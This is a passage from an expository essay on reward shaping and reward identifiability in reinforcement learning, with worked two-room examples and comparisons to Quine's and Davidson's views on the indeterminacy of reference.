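The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. After T steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain. Because the discount is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards 0 as T grows, so the added terms sum to −Φ(s₀) over an endless run.

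The agent cannot affect this sum, because s₀ is the state it starts from. Every path that starts in s loses exactly Φ(s). If chance plays a part in where the agent goes, the average over paths loses Φ(s) too. So for every action a,

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The values of all the actions available in s shift by the same amount, so the best action is still the best. We have not assumed anything about the transition probabilities, so the result holds whatever they are, provided that the agent's discount factor is the γ in the formula.

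The same reasoning applies to suboptimal policies. If a policy's value in some state was 3 below the optimum before shaping, it is still 3 below afterwards. *Reward Shaping* points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal.

### The two rooms after shaping

In the two-room example, where the discount is 0.5, let Φ(Left) = 0 and Φ(Right) = 10. The four possible steps now have these rewards:

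| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to Left | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Left to Right | 1 | 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5 | 6 |
| Right to Right | 1 | 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5 | −4 |
| Right to Left | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

Staying in Right now costs 4 a step, whereas staying in Left is free. Someone who saw only the new rewards might guess that the agent should keep out of Right. To check, we can work out what the old plan is worth. Staying in Right for ever gives V(Right) = −4 + 0.5 × V(Right), so V(Right) = −8. Moving there from Left gives V(Left) = 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = 2. As before, we take each action once and then go back to the plan:

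| Room | Action | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | stay | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Left | move | 2 | 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = 2 |
| Right | stay | 2 | −4 + 0.5 × (−8) = −8 |
| Right | move | 1 | −10 + 0.5 × 2 = −9 |

The old plan is still the only optimal policy. In Left, the immediate 6 outweighs the later losses, which come to 4 after discounting. In Right, both actions are worse by 10, so leaving is still worse than staying by 1. The agent can't profit by returning to Left for another 6, because it loses 10 on each return trip.

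A different potential makes the problem very easy. Both rooms originally had a value of 2, so we can set Φ to 2 in both. The added term is then 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 for every step, which leaves a reward of 0 for ending in Right and −1 for ending in Left. The optimal value of each room is now 0, and the agent can find the best action by looking only at the reward for the next step. Klassen notes that using the optimal values as potentials always has this effect. Engineers rarely know those values in advance, but they can estimate them. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and 80% of its attempted moves succeed. The potential is therefore minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

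### Adding the same amount to every reward

The last potential lowered every reward by 1. Any constant shift works in the same way if the agent never stops acting. To add c to every reward, set Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) for every state. The added term is then

γ × (−c/(1 − γ)) + c/(1 − γ) = c.

Adding a constant c to every reward adds the same total to every path. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) gives this total as c/(1 − γ), so every value rises by that amount.

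Constant shifts can fail if the agent's actions affect when the episode ends. In the bicycle example, adding 2 to the reward for every step turns the penalty of 1 into a gain of 1. A detour then earns 2, so the agent again does better to delay reaching the goal. To exclude such cases, Skalse and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a terminal state, which the agent never leaves and where it earns 0. They require Φ to be 0 there, which rules out every constant potential except 0.

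Utility theory allows a constant shift without any such condition because it usually deals with single decisions, where every option lasts one step and so gains the same amount.

A fixed time limit causes a different problem, because γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to 0 before the episode ends. Suppose the agent starts in Left and takes only one step, with γ = 0.5, Φ(Left) = 10 and Φ(Right) = 0. Moving originally earned 1 and staying earned 0. After shaping, moving earns 1 − 10 = −9 and staying earns 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5, so staying is better under the shaped reward. *Reward Shaping* corrects this by subtracting the discounted potential of the final state, which is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for Left and 0 for Right. Staying then earns −10 and moving still earns −9, so moving is again better by 1.

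### Why no other added term is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Fix the states, the actions and the discount, and let F(s, a, s') be a term added to the reward. If F does not have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then, as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* spell out, there are some transition probabilities and some original reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

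The theorem does not imply that such a term changes the optimal policy in every case. Suppose we add a bonus for moving from Left to Right in the two rooms, with no penalty for going back. With a bonus of 5, the optimal policy is to keep shuttling between the rooms. Starting from Right, this is worth 4, compared with 2 for staying put. With a bonus of 1.5, shuttling from Right is worth only about 1.67, and the original policy stays optimal. Now suppose the original reward is instead 1 for a step that ends in Left and 0 otherwise. Without a bonus, the agent should stay in Left, but the bonus of 1.5 makes shuttling optimal. Whether this bonus changes the optimal policy therefore depends on the original reward, whereas potential shaping preserves the optimal policy with both rewards.

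If an added term is potential shaping, it gives the same discounted total to any two routes with the same start, the same end and the same number of steps. An agent can get from Left to Right in two steps by staying first or by moving first. With a bonus of 5 for the move, staying first earns 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in bonuses and moving first earns 5, so the bonus is not potential shaping. With potentials of 0 for Left and 10 for Right, staying first adds 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and moving first adds 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5.

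Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to physics, where the work done against gravity depends on the heights at which a journey starts and ends but not on the route. The comparison also helps to explain the converse. Suppose that F gives the same total to every endless path from a given state, and call that total T(s). The total from s equals the term for the first step plus the discounted total from the next state, so

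T(s) = F(s, a, s') + γT(s').

If we set Φ(s) = −T(s) and rearrange, we get F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). So any term that adds the same total to every path from the same state is potential shaping. A term that is not potential shaping must add more to one path than to another from the same state, say 3 more. We can then design an environment in which the agent has to choose between these two paths, and an original reward that favours the second path by 1. Adding F makes the first path better by 2, which changes the optimal choice. A full proof also has to handle pairs of paths that cross.

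The 1999 proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. That is often too cautious. An engineer may not know where the walls in a grid are, for example, but does know that the agent cannot jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge usually doesn't make other bonuses safe. Potential shaping remains the only safe addition as long as, whenever two different next states are possible from a state, one action might lead to the first and a different action might lead to the second. Some condition of this kind is necessary because, if each state had only one action, the agent would have no choices to make and any added term would be harmless.

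Positive scaling is not a counterexample to the converse, because the theorem is about a fixed term that has to be safe with every original reward. Multiplying the two-room reward by 10 amounts to adding 9 for every step that ends in Right. If the original reward were instead 1 for each step that ends in Left, adding the same 9 for Right would make the agent go to the wrong room. Scaling is safe because the amount it adds depends on the original reward, so *Inverse RL* is mistaken in describing it as a special case of the theorem.

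### Moving reward between the possible results of an action

If we know the transition probabilities, we can make further changes. Suppose an agent can toss a fair coin. One reward function gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and another gives −99 for heads and 100 for tails. Both average 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to treat them differently. Most people would care a great deal which game they were playing, but the standard model accounts for risk aversion only if the rewards already include it.

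Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution, where S' stands for the state in which the agent ends up. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

the average of R₁(s, a, s') = the average of R₂(s, a, s'),

where the averages are again over the possible next states. Since each action's average reward stays the same, every policy has the same value in every state as it did before. Potential shaping changes these values, although it doesn't change the differences between actions.

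Steps with a probability of 0 do not affect the averages, so their rewards can be anything. In the two rooms, staying in Left never takes the agent to Right, so we could set the reward for staying in Left and ending up in Right to a million and the agent would never collect it. This is the only kind of S'-redistribution available in that example, because each action has only one possible result.

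The whole class disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate point out that we can always convert a reward function to this simpler kind by averaging over the next states, without changing any values. But the replacement is equivalent only for one set of transition probabilities. If the coin were weighted, for example, the two games would have different averages.

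### Every change that works in one environment

Scaling, shaping and redistribution are not the only changes that preserve the optimal policies in a particular environment. The agent only needs to know which actions are best, so we can also change how much worse the other actions are. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of optimality-preserving transformations. In their definition, R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if we can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state so that, for every state s and action a,

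the average of R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') ≤ Ψ(s),

and the two sides are equal exactly when a is one of the optimal actions in s under R₁.

Here, Ψ is the value function for R₂. The left-hand side is what the agent gets if it takes action a and the next state is worth Ψ(s'). The inequality means that no action in s is worth more than Ψ(s). At least one action is optimal under R₁, so at least one is worth exactly Ψ(s). The best action in every state s is therefore worth Ψ(s). This condition defines the optimal values, and only one set of numbers satisfies it. The actions that achieve these values are optimal under R₂, and by definition they are the same actions that are optimal under R₁.

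Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, the condition holds when Ψ is the optimal values under R₂. So the definition covers exactly the reward functions that have the same optimal policies as R₁ in the given environment.

We can also use the definition as a recipe:

1. Choose any value Ψ(s) for each state.
2. For each optimal action, set the average reward to Ψ(s) minus the discounted average of Ψ(s').
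3. For each other action, choose any average reward below that amount.

Let Ψ be 0 in both rooms. The second step then requires a reward of 0 for moving from Left to Right and for staying in Right. The other two actions can have any negative rewards, such as −1 for staying in Left and −1,000 for moving from Right to Left. The optimal policy is still to move to Right and stay there.

No combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution produces these rewards from the original ones. Originally, the wrong action was worse than the right one by 1 in both rooms, but now the gaps are 1 and 1,000. Shaping and redistribution don't change these gaps, and scaling multiplies both by the same number, so the gaps would have stayed equal.

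Changing the gaps can change the ranking of policies that are not optimal. Consider an agent that starts in Left and either always stays where it is or always moves. Under the original reward, always staying is worth 0 and always moving is worth about 1.33. Under the new one, always staying is worth −2 and always moving is worth about −667, because the agent loses 1,000 every time it leaves Right. The ranking of these two policies reverses even though the best policy is the same. This matters because, as Skalse and colleagues note, a learning algorithm may never find the best policy, so one might want to preserve the order of all policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution.

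The two-room example shows exactly what each set of changes leaves fixed. A reward function there consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of two rooms, two actions and two next rooms. Four of them belong to impossible steps, so redistribution can set them to anything. For any reward function with the same optimal policy, shaping can bring the values of both rooms to 0, which makes the rewards for the two correct steps 0 as well. The remaining two numbers are the gaps in Left and Right. Scaling can make either gap equal to 1, but it can't change the ratio between them, which fixes the order of all policies. The optimality-preserving transformations can also change this ratio, as long as both gaps stay positive.

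### One environment or all of them

How much freedom there is to change a reward depends on what stays fixed. The definitions that Skalse and Abate use make this explicit, since some of them depend on the transition probabilities and some on the discount:

| Change of reward | Transition probabilities for which it is safe | Discounts for which it is safe | Order of all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
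| Positive scaling | all | all | stays the same |
| Potential shaping | all | the γ in the formula | stays the same |
| S'-redistribution | those that keep the averages equal | all | stays the same |
| Other optimality-preserving transformations | guaranteed only for the given ones | guaranteed only for the given one | can change |

An engineer who must choose a bonus before knowing the environment is therefore limited to potential shaping. But an observer who sees an agent act optimally in one known environment cannot rule out any optimality-preserving transformation of its reward, even if the observer knows every optimal action in every state. For example, the best behaviour in the two rooms is the same whether the penalty for leaving Right is 1 or 1,000.

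## The view that a reward class is semantic indeterminacy in exact form

Quine's linguist and the observer of the two rooms both have evidence that fits several hypotheses equally well. On the first of the three views, they face the same problem, and the theorems about rewards give it an exact form. Nobody seems to have defended this view in print, so the links drawn here between the two literatures are inferences.

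### One form for both arguments

Skalse and colleagues treat each source of evidence as a function f, which maps a reward function to the data an observer would have, in unlimited supply, if the agent had that reward. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). They call this division of all possible reward functions the invariance partition of f. Each group is a reward class, since the data can identify the group but not which of its members is the agent's reward.

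Suppose the data are the optimal actions in each of the two rooms. In either room the best action may be to stay, to move, or both equally, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 classes. In general, according to Skalse's 2025 doctoral thesis, there are (2^m − 1)^n classes for m actions and n states. The all-zero reward now shares a class only with other rewards that make every action optimal. But an observer can rule out that class only by seeing all the optimal actions, because an indifferent agent that happens always to move to Right looks the same as one that wants to be there.

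The inputs could be interpretations of a language instead of reward functions, with the truth values of all the language's sentences as the output. Two interpretations then belong to the same class if they make the same sentences true, and applying a proxy function to an interpretation always gives one in the same class.

In the case of London, Everest and the Moon, each of the three names can stand for any of the three objects, which gives 27 possibilities. "Is foggy" can have 8 extensions and "is older than" can have 512, so there are 27 × 8 × 512 = 110,592 interpretations with this domain. Exactly six agree with the original on every sentence, and these are the ones that come from rearranging the objects. By a standard result in logic, interpretations with finite domains agree on every sentence only if some one-to-one mapping turns one into the other. For finite domains, proxy functions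 therefore give the whole class of interpretations that agree on every sentence, just as the optimality-preserving transformations give the whole class for rewards. Infinite domains allow further interpretations, such as those from the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem.

Skalse and colleagues also order sources of evidence by ambiguity. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if any two reward functions that give the same data under f also give the same data under g. The same test applies to uses of a reward function, such as calculating an optimal policy. If f is no more ambiguous than that calculation, any reward function that fits the data from f will lead to a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

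### What a noisy agent reveals

An optimal agent's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, and their frequency shows the size of the gap. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking the action and then acting optimally. The positive number β, called the inverse temperature, is higher for agents that make fewer mistakes. With two actions, the formula reduces to

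probability of the better action = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between the two values.

In the two-room example, the gap is 1 in both rooms. At β = 1, the agent moves from Left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. Tripling every reward raises the gap to 3 and the probability to 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. An optimal agent would move every time in both cases. An observer who knows β can also recover the gap from the agent's probability of moving. Odds of 0.731 to 0.269 are about 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, the original gap.

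Positive scaling is therefore no longer hidden. Potential shaping is still hidden because it changes the values of both actions by the same amount, and S'-redistribution is still hidden because it changes neither value. Skalse and colleagues prove that only combinations of these two transformations remain hidden. Their result assumes unlimited data, which matters when mistakes are rare. If the penalty for leaving Right were 1,000, the agent would leave it about once in 10⁴³⁴ steps, and nobody could ever distinguish that penalty from one of 500.

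The result also assumes that the observer knows β. An agent with the original rewards and β = 3 also moves from Left with probability 0.953, so behaviour alone determines only the product of β and the gap. This is a mild case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise about agents whose rationality is unknown.

Recent work often uses a similar model, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward classes are the same as for Boltzmann-rational agents. If rewards depend only on the state and action, those that produce the same behaviour can differ only by shaping, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards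 may also differ on steps that the agent has no chance of taking.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities always belongs to the reward class. In the two rooms with β = 1, this gives ln 0.731 = −0.313 for the better action and ln 0.269 = −1.313 for the worse one. These are the original rewards of 1 and 0, each lowered by 1.313, and a constant shift of this kind is potential shaping. This reward function is especially useful to the indeterminacy view because anyone with a full record of the behaviour could write it down without any idea of what the agent was trying to do, and it would fit as well as any other.

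### Comparisons and lotteries

Instead of watching an agent, we can ask a judge which of two stretches of behaviour is better. Suppose the judge prefers the one with the higher total reward, but makes mistakes according to the same formula with β = 1. If the stretches can have any length, including zero, the judge can compare the single step from Left to Right with doing nothing. The judge prefers the step with probability 0.731 under the original reward of 1, and with probability 0.998 under the shaped reward of 6 from the earlier example. These comparisons therefore distinguish two reward functions that give an agent exactly the same behaviour.

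A judge who never makes mistakes reveals less about the rewards, because tripling every reward leaves the judge's ranking of the stretches unchanged, so we can't infer the scale from it. When chance is involved, we may not even be able to infer which action is best. Suppose an agent has one choice before the episode ends, between a certain reward of 1 and a coin toss for 3 or 0. The toss is better, with an average of 1.5. If we replace the 3 with 1.5, the average falls to 0.75 and the certain reward is better, but the judge still ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

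We can fix this by asking the judge to choose between lotteries, such as a certain 1 against the coin toss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such choices fix a utility function up to positive scaling and a constant shift. Skalse and colleagues work out what this means for rewards. Their main results are as follows:

| Unlimited evidence | Changes of reward that stay hidden | Is the scale known? |
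|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions in one environment | all optimality-preserving transformations | no |
| Boltzmann-rational policy, with β known | potential shaping and S'-redistribution | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | changes to impossible steps | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths from the start | shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps | yes |
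| Noiseless comparisons of stretches of any length | positive scaling and changes to impossible steps, plus others in some environments | no |
| Choices between lotteries over whole paths | positive scaling, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps | no |

Skalse and colleagues warn that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. People's mistakes are unlikely to follow the assumed form exactly.

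### Language models trained on preferences

Developers often train language models on comparisons of this kind. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that fits their choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x is

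1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

A number c(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels when we add it to both scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.731, and so do scores of 102 and 101. This is potential shaping in a one-step decision process, where the prompt is the starting state, the answer is the only action, and Φ(x) = −c(x). The formula leaves only the zero point free, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls the reward "scale-free". Tripling the scores from 2 and 1 to 6 and 3 raises the probability to 0.953.

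*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the freedom to add c(x) "more than a technicality", because it means that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device. If a poem scores 5 and a proof written for another prompt scores 3, the training comparisons give no reason to think that the poem answers its prompt better than the proof answers its own. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains when scores are comparable. For a fixed list of items, enough comparisons fix the scores up to one shared constant, provided that chains of comparisons link all the items. Otherwise, each unconnected group can have its own constant. A reward model may still score consistently across prompts because it has learned features that they share, but that consistency comes from how the model generalises, not from direct comparison.

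### Whether more circumstances would help

Testing the agent with other transition probabilities would not remove this ambiguity. Putnam made a similar point about reference, using interpretations that agree in every possible situation. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, as long as the discount stays the same. For example, suppose the door between the rooms sticks, so that half of the agent's attempts to move from Left fail. Moving from Left is then worth 1.33 and staying is worth 0.67, both under the original reward and under the shaped one that gives 6 for reaching Right.

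Other changes of reward preserve the optimal policy only in some environments. Suppose that the agent receives a penalty of 1 for staying in Left and a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for leaving Right. In the original environment, the agent should go to Right in either case. Now make the floor in Right slippery, so that at every step there the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of sliding back into Left and incurring the penalty for leaving. The agent should still go to Right if that penalty is 1, but should stay in Left if it is 1,000.

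Some interpretations are likewise ruled out when the evidence grows from the actual truth values to the truth values in every possible situation. The London scheme fits this larger body of evidence only if it defines "is foggy" through the proxies instead of listing what the predicate applies to. For both rewards and interpretations, new circumstances would rule out some rivals but not others. If new circumstances would rule out a rival, the present evidence only underdetermines the choice. Quine's thesis requires rivals that no circumstances would rule out, and potential shaping provides them.

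Even with these rivals, the claim that an agent has a certain reward still has content. According to *Efficient Inference*, the reward functions that fit a noisy agent's behaviour differ only by one free number for each state. With 100 states and 10 actions, a reward function that depends on the state and action consists of 1,000 numbers. The behaviour leaves 100 of them free and fixes the other 900, so almost any reward function picked at random would not fit the behaviour. Quine's indeterminacy also has limits. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the rabbit story, the speaker says no to "Gavagai?" when an owl is present, which rules out "owl" as a translation.

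### From equal evidence to no fact

So far, all of this is compatible with a true reward function that cannot be identified from the evidence, and the researchers who proved the theorems assume there is one. Skalse and colleagues start with a "true reward function" and conclude only that it is ambiguous, or partially identifiable. In the 2025 thesis, Skalse writes that anyone who uses inverse reinforcement learning to understand an agent's motives needs to capture its "true intentions". *The Alignment Auditor* likewise tries to infer a "latent reward parameter". The mathematics does not depend on this assumption, and it does not support the claim that there is no true reward either, because the invariance partition divides up all reward functions whether or not any agent has one.

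*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains that Quine's indeterminacy requires more than empirical equivalence. Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence, and physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same arrangements of fundamental physical states. Quine held that rival translations can be equivalent in both senses, whereas rival theories in physics are equivalent only empirically. In terms of partitions, two hypotheses must share a class even when the data are all the physical facts, not just behaviour.

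According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine held that the only facts about meaning are those that people can gather from "overt behavior in observable circumstances". His argument for indeterminacy depends on this premise. If only behaviour could make a translation correct, and several translations fit the behaviour equally well, then none of them is uniquely correct.

The matching premise about rewards would be that an agent's goals consist only in how it would behave in every possible circumstance. Then there would be no fact about whether the two-room agent pursues the original reward or the shaped one. There would still be a fact about whether the penalty for leaving Right is 1 or 1,000, because the agent would behave differently on the slippery floor depending on the penalty. So even with this premise, many reward classes are too large to count as indeterminacy.

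A realist about goals will reject the premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Blackburn, Searle and Glock that Quine's conclusion would leave speakers unable to say what their own words mean, although they seem to know this in a way that other people don't. Someone could likewise claim to know her own goals in a way that others don't. Suppose rewards stand for how each step feels. The original reward then describes steady contentment in Right, while the shaped one describes a burst of pleasure on arrival followed by endless discomfort. She would surely know which life she was living, even if she behaved the same way in both. This reply works only if rewards stand for feelings, which the theory of decision processes does not require.

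The realist can also look inside the agent. Two computer programs could plan a route through the rooms, one using the original rewards and the other using the shaped ones. Both would go to Right and stay there, but one program would contain a 1 where the other has a 6. The programs would differ physically, so by Quine's own test there can be a fact about which reward each uses. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction* raises the similar possibility that facts about the nervous system, or about causal links between words and things, might settle what words refer to when behaviour does not. Quine did not object to such facts in principle. In a reply to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, printed with *Replies to Smart* (1968), he described a disposition as "a hypothetical state of the internal mechanism". He could answer that internal differences affect meaning only if they change what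 people are disposed to say, but this restates the premise that the realist rejects.

Some philosophers doubt Quine's conclusion even if they grant his premise. Taylor (2016), in *Quine on matters of fact*, agrees that Quine meant physical equivalence when he said there was no fact of the matter, but argues that Quine's arguments establish only a strictly weaker conclusion. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* criticises a more optimistic idea, associated with Lewis and Davidson, that someone who knew all the physical facts could use theorems about rational choice to work out what an agent believes and desires. If this can't be done, the reason may be that there is no fact to find, or that the facts about desire are not physical.

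The indeterminacy view is more convincing for an agent that stores no reward function. The two-room agent might consist only of the rule "in Left, move; in Right, stay", which fits the original reward and the shaped one equally well. If a programmer produced the rule by training with one of these rewards, the realist can say that this history determines the agent's goal, much as a causal theorist says that the history of the word "London" determines what it refers to. But the realist then has to explain why an agent's history should settle what it is pursuing now, when training with the other reward could have produced an identical rule.

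## The view that equivalent rewards differ only in notation

Davidson agreed with Quine that no fact makes one reference scheme right and the others wrong, but denied that anything is therefore missing. He compared choosing a scheme to choosing numbers in utility theory. If 1, 2 and 3 represent how much someone values, say, tea, coffee and cocoa, then −17, −2 and 13 represent the same preferences equally well. He added that "indeterminacy of this kind cannot be of genuine concern" (passage quoted in Pietroski 1994, *A Defense of Derangement*).

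Multiplying the small numbers by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the others. On both scales, cocoa is best and coffee is halfway between tea and cocoa. Someone who maximises expected value will therefore be indifferent between coffee and a coin toss for tea or cocoa, since both have an expected value of 2 on the first scale and −2 on the second. After the conversion, cocoa no longer has three times the value of tea, and tea has a negative value, but no choice between drinks, or between lotteries over drinks, depends on either of these.

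Davidson made the same point about Fahrenheit and Celsius. As Pietroski explains, many temperature scales work and no fact determines which is correct, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about how hot the water is. In another of Davidson's examples, a yardstick is both a yard long and 36 inches long, and both measurements describe the same length.

If rewards are like this, the two-room agent has a definite goal, and the original and shaped rewards both describe it. Asking which of them the agent really pursues would be like asking whether water really freezes at 0°C or at 32°F. This view agrees with the indeterminacy view that no fact picks out one member of the class, but it holds that the goal is whatever all the members have in common, and so is still definite.

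### Facts and artefacts of a scale

Measurement theory gives a test for what the members of a class have in common. Johnson, in *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics*, explains it with temperature. We start with comparisons that involve no numbers, such as whether the difference between two temperatures is at least as great as the difference between two others. A representation theorem shows that, if these comparisons meet certain conditions, we can assign numbers to temperatures so that greater differences in temperature always get greater numerical differences. A uniqueness theorem then describes all the assignments that work. If f is one of them, g is another exactly when

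g = αf + β, where α is positive.

For Celsius and Fahrenheit, α is 1.8 and β is 32. A statement is meaningful if it has the same truth value on every assignment that works, and otherwise it is an artefact of the scale. For example, 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. "The second temperature is twice the first" is an artefact, because it is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit. "The second rise is twice the first" is meaningful, because the rises are 10 and 20 degrees in Celsius and 18 and 36 degrees in Fahrenheit.

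Different quantities allow different conversions. Weight has a natural zero, so we can convert it only by multiplying, which is why "twice as heavy" is meaningful. *On measurement scales* states the general rule that we should infer only claims that remain true under every conversion the scale allows. According to Rizza (2025), Suppes and Zinnes worked out in 1963 what would be required to measure a wide range of psychological traits in this way.

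We can apply the same test to rewards. Here the allowed conversions are positive scaling and potential shaping, and the shaped reward is the earlier one with potentials of 0 for Left and 10 for Right:

| Statement | Original reward | Shaped reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in Right earns more per step than staying in Left | true (1 and 0) | false (−4 and 0) | artefact |
| An agent that starts in Right can expect as much as one that starts in Left | true (2 and 2) | false (−8 and 2) | artefact |
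| In Right, staying is better than leaving | true (2 and 1) | true (−8 and −9) | meaningful |
| The wrong action costs as much in Left as in Right | true (1 and 1) | true (1 and 1) | meaningful |

Under both rewards, the wrong action is exactly 1 worse than the right one, but this number is still an artefact because rescaling the rewards changes it. The number becomes meaningful if the evidence fixes the scale. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent does this when the observer knows how error-prone the agent is.

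Linguists often call a rival theory a "notational variant" to dismiss it. Johnson thinks they should collect such variants, because comparing them is often the only way to find out which parts of a theory describe anything real. For example, in a tree diagram of a sentence, the order of the branches can matter but their lengths and angles do not. Johnson's advice is good for rewards too, because nobody could tell from the shaped reward's four numbers that the loss of 4 for staying in Right is an artefact without knowing which other rewards are in the class.

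### Choosing one reward function from each class

If the rewards in an equivalence class differ only in notation, we can agree to use one of them and ignore the rest, much as physicists do when they fix a gauge. Researchers call the chosen one the canonical reward.

One method uses each reward function's optimal values as the potential. If V(s) is the optimal value of state s, we add γV(s') − V(s) to the reward. With the original two-room reward, this lowers the reward for every step by 1, as we saw earlier. With the shaped reward, the values are 2 for Left and −8 for Right. The reward for moving from Left to Right is then 6 + 0.5 × (−8) − 2 = 0, and the reward for staying in Right is −4 + 0.5 × (−8) + 8 = 0. Both reward functions become the same, giving 0 for steps that end in Right and −1 for steps that end in Left.

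This always works for shaping, because shaping with a potential Φ lowers every optimal value from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). When we use the lowered values as the new potential, every Φ cancels:

R + [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + [γ(V(s') − Φ(s')) − (V(s) − Φ(s))] = R + γV(s') − V(s).

But finding V requires solving the decision problem. Jenner and colleagues give a rule that needs only a list of the possible steps and a weight for each. They define a reward function's divergence at each state. When all the weights are equal, this is the sum of the rewards for steps out of the state minus γ times the sum of the rewards for steps into it. A step from a state to itself counts in both sums. They prove that every class of rewards related by shaping contains exactly one member whose divergence is 0 in every state. This member also has the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards.

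In the two rooms, this gives a different canonical reward from the first method:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical reward from optimal values | Divergence-free reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to Left | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Left to Right | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right to Right | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right to Left | 0 | −10 | −1 | −0.2 |

We can check the last column at Left. The steps out of Left have rewards of −0.6 and 0.2, which sum to −0.4. The steps into it have rewards of −0.6 and −0.2, which sum to −0.8. Half of that is also −0.4, so the divergence is 0. The squares of the four rewards sum to 0.8, compared with 2 for the original reward and 152 for the shaped one.

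Neither canonical reward is a better candidate for what the agent is really after. They come from different conventions, and changing the weights or the discount would alter the divergence-free reward again. Canonical rewards therefore cannot show a realist which reward is the true one. On the notation view, this is to be expected, because choosing a canonical reward is like agreeing to use Celsius, which would not be a discovery about heat.

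### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Canonical rewards are useful for comparing reward functions. A researcher who has inferred a reward from behaviour may want to know how close it is to the one the designers intended. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because the original and shaped rewards have very different values but lead to the same behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a solution in 2021, a distance measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which converts both rewards to a canonical form before comparing them. Jenner and colleagues criticise this canonical form because it uses rewards for steps known to be impossible. EPIC may therefore measure two functions as far apart even if they give the same rewards for everything the agent can do, for example if one of them gives a million for choosing to stay in Left but ending up in Right. They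 add that a later attempt by Wulfe and colleagues to fix this still uses some steps that do not occur, and can replace a reward with one from a different class.

A more general family of measures, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also removes differences of scale. The recipe is to find the canonical form of each reward, divide it by its size, and measure the distance between the results. We can try this in the two rooms with the divergence-free rewards, taking the size to be the square root of the sum of the squares. The distance then lies between 0 and 2:

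- The original and shaped rewards are at a distance of 0, and so are the original reward and ten times that reward.
- A reward of 1 for ending in Left, instead of Right, is at a distance of 2 from the original.
- A reward of −1 for staying in Left and −1,000 for leaving Right is at a distance of about 1.09 from the original. (Its divergence-free form is 99.3, −199.6, 400.2 and −299.9, in the order of the table.)

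The reward with the penalty of 1,000 has the same optimal policy as the original but ranks the other policies differently, so a distance of this kind treats raising the penalty for leaving Right from 1 to 1,000 as a real difference. It treats changing the reward for entering Right from 1 to 6 as notation, provided that shaping changes the other rewards to match. Someone who cares only about optimal behaviour in these rooms would count both changes as notation. Whoever designs the measure therefore has to decide first which differences it should ignore.

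### Whether rival reference schemes contradict each other

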